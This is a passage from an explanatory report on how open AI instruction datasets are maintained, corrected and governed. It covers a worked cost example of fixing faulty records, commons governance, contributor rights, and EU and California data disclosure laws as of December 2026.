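3. The card for Everyday-Refined says only that it contains "improved open data", so nobody knows to contact its curator. The questions are unchanged, however, and a search for their hashes across the host's datasets finds 400 matches. If the curator had reworded the questions too, the trail would end here.
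4. Harbour-8B's page lists Everyday-Refined as training data, so the host can alert the company. The company can email its own customers, but it doesn't know who downloaded the model.

The company should first test Harbour-8B on the 20 questions, because the model might have learned the right deadline elsewhere. Harbour-8B gets 14 wrong, so the company decides to retrain it.

A common estimate of the computing needed is six operations per parameter per token. If the records average 1,000 tokens and the company goes through them twice, it trains on 400 million tokens:

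6 × 8 billion parameters × 400 million tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

A graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about 13 hours, which costs $40 at $3 an hour. The company must also repeat the preference tuning that followed, which costs $200 according to the table. The table's figures assume that everyone's time costs $50 an hour and that each answer takes five minutes to check and correct.

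| Who | Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeAnswers volunteers | Correct 600 answers, write the advisory | 56 | $2,800 |
| Everyday-Mix curator | Replace 600 records, publish a new version | 4 | $200 |
| Everyday-Refined curator | Trace and correct 400 records | 36 | $1,800 |
| Harbour-8B's maker | Retrain, test and release | 80 | $4,240 |
| **Total** | | **176** | **$9,040** |

Computing accounts for only $240 of this, because instruction data is used late in training. If the company had also mixed the records into pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, a full repeat would take about 500,000 processor hours and cost $1.5 million. The company would almost certainly look for a cheaper fix.

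The volunteers have the second-largest cost in the table and earn nothing from the model, so they might reasonably delete the 600 answers instead of correcting them. The table also leaves out developers who have built on Harbour-8B. They would each have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version, and many would never hear about it. Anyone still running the old version on their own computer would keep getting the wrong deadline.

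### Datasets as a commons

When everyone benefits from a dataset but only a few volunteers repair it, the problem resembles one that economists have long studied in fisheries and shared pastures. Elinor Ostrom found that communities could look after such resources for centuries without privatizing them or handing them to the state, and she identified eight principles shared by the arrangements that lasted. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to data, models and computing power.

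Garrido-Merchán argues that a dataset can need this kind of protection because the effort of curating, documenting and hosting it is limited, even though copying it uses nothing up. OpenAssistant fits this account, since the project ran out of capacity for moderation while its records stayed plentiful.

Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes a commons from open access, in which anyone may take from a resource and no rules protect it. Most open instruction datasets are closer to open access. To become a commons in Ostrom's sense, they would need rules that the affected people can help change, monitors who answer to those people, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the offence. A curator who republished share-alike records under an MIT label might first get a private message, then a public warning on the dataset page, and lose the page only after ignoring both.

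Hugging Face already has penalties of varying severity, but the company alone writes the rules and applies them. The Python Software Foundation, with its elected board, is closer to Ostrom's model. Dataset curators and users could similarly elect a panel to handle advisories and complaints. The datasets could stay on Hugging Face, but the company would have to agree to act on the panel's findings.

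Fishing communities can also see who is fishing, whereas nobody can see who trains on a public dataset. Sanctions would therefore reach careless publishers but not companies that take the data and contribute nothing. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper that grew out of a workshop with the Open Source Initiative, suggests that some data should come with conditions, such as an obligation to share any improved version. Tarkowski accepts that restrictions meant to stop free-riding could leave everyone with less open AI, including the communities they were meant to protect.

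The white paper lists six groups with a stake in a dataset, including the people who collect it, the people it describes, the companies that train on it and the general public. This list is fairer than "developers and users", but a volunteer project would probably struggle to consult all six groups. Tarkowski also concedes that few data trusts or cooperatives have worked in practice and even fewer have grown large. Garrido-Merchán's paper classifies such arrangements but doesn't test whether the datasets they produce contain fewer errors.

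### What contributors may ask for

Contributors have an especially strong claim among the people with a stake in a dataset, because it is their work. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle, an Indian civic technology group that tried to give contributors a larger role. One researcher worked with the group for eight months in 2024 and did 12 interviews with contributors and staff. Tattle was building a list of more than 650 abusive terms in four languages and a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing how safely language models respond. Neither is an instruction dataset, but both raise the same questions about ownership.

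Contributors changed the datasets in ways that ordinary annotators can't. They proposed a new category, "profession", for the list of slurs because some insults aimed at women also demean sex workers. They also argued for widening the topic of the prompts from sex-related crimes to sexual violence.

Tattle then had to decide whether social media companies could use the list of slurs, whether they should pay, and whether contributors should get a share or be able to refuse particular uses. Most contributors said Tattle should make these decisions. They leaned towards giving the platforms access, even for free, if it would protect some of the people being abused. One contributor pressed for more independence and more control over licensing. Many contributors were activists or journalists who faced physical danger, and online abuse was not their most urgent problem.

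A right to vote on a dataset's future may therefore go largely unused. Twelve interviews at one organisation are too few to establish this, and people who have never had such a right may not have thought about how they would use it. A project could let those who care elect a representative, without requiring anyone else to take part.

Fair treatment also costs more. Tattle paid about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India, and later shared out the money left in the budget. If all 23 contributors to the Hindi prompts had attended all six workshops, their pay would have totaled about $4,200, or $2.10 per prompt. Alpaca's model-written records cost about one cent each. Tattle's funder supported the project as a pilot, and Tattle learned that it was unlikely to get funding to work this way on a larger scale.

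Of contributors' claims, withdrawal conflicts most directly with registry rules. After the left-pad incident, npm stopped authors from removing packages that others depended on. A person who regrets donating a private conversation has a much better reason to withdraw it than a programmer in a naming dispute has to withdraw a package, and a training run rarely breaks because one record is missing. Curators could therefore let people withdraw their own words at any time while making it hard to withdraw the whole collection. Withdrawal would apply only to future versions, since the usual open licences can't be revoked for people who already have a copy. European data protection law gives people a separate right to have personal data erased, regardless of the licence. A curator can honour either kind of request only if each record has an identifier that links it to its contributor, and the curator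 may have to keep that link private.

### The law in December 2026

Three laws affect open training data or open-source maintenance, and all three impose duties only on people other than ordinary dataset publishers.

| Law | Who has duties | Does it reach a dataset's publisher? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Only one who also provides such a model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
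| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Only one who also develops such a system | In force, with a court challenge pending |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers and open-source stewards of products with digital elements | Not for plain text | Steward duties apply from 11 December 2027 |

The AI Act requires model providers, including those of free and open models, to publish a summary of their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that went on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *General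 FAQ*.

A provider has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", which the European Commission defines as more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. The Tülu 3 mixture has less than one billion, assuming 1,000 tokens per record. The provider could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets, so the maintainer of an instruction dataset couldn't use the summaries to find out which large models had trained on it.

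Instruction datasets would show up more often in summaries from companies that fine-tune somebody else's model, because those summaries cover only the added data. But most such companies don't have to publish one. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if modifying it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In the example above, Harbour-8B's instruction training used about 0.003% as much computing as its pretraining.

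Small open projects were among the first to comply. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish Bielik and Bria AI's image generator, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus got the best marks, while Microsoft's document left out whole sections. Enforcement was still months away, so the search doesn't show what the large companies publish now. The researchers also had great difficulty finding the summaries and suggested that the EU's AI Office host them all in one place. A curator who needed to report a fault in a dataset could then at least search for models whose summaries named it.

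According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. It also opened a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with it.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners. It has no size threshold like the EU's 3%, and it covers people who substantially modify a system, which can include fine-tuning. So on paper it reaches small developers and small datasets that the EU form misses. How much developers must disclose depends on how general a "high-level" summary may be. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list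 of individual works.

xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to stop California from enforcing the law against it while its lawsuit continues, after a lower court refused. The state replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

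The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and devices, creates a legal category for organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. These organisations are called open-source software stewards. From December 2027 they must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they don't face the Act's fines. The Act defines software as computer code, so it doesn't cover a file of questions and answers, although it might cover a program published alongside the file.

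The steward category could still be a useful model for datasets, because it gives some duties to the organisation behind a shared resource without treating it like a company selling a product. A dataset steward might have to publish a contact address, keep a list of known faults and warn users when a serious one is found. These duties would fall on an organisation such as Ai2, not on the volunteers who wrote the records. A dataset like OpenAssistant's, whose project has closed, might have no organisation left to take them on.
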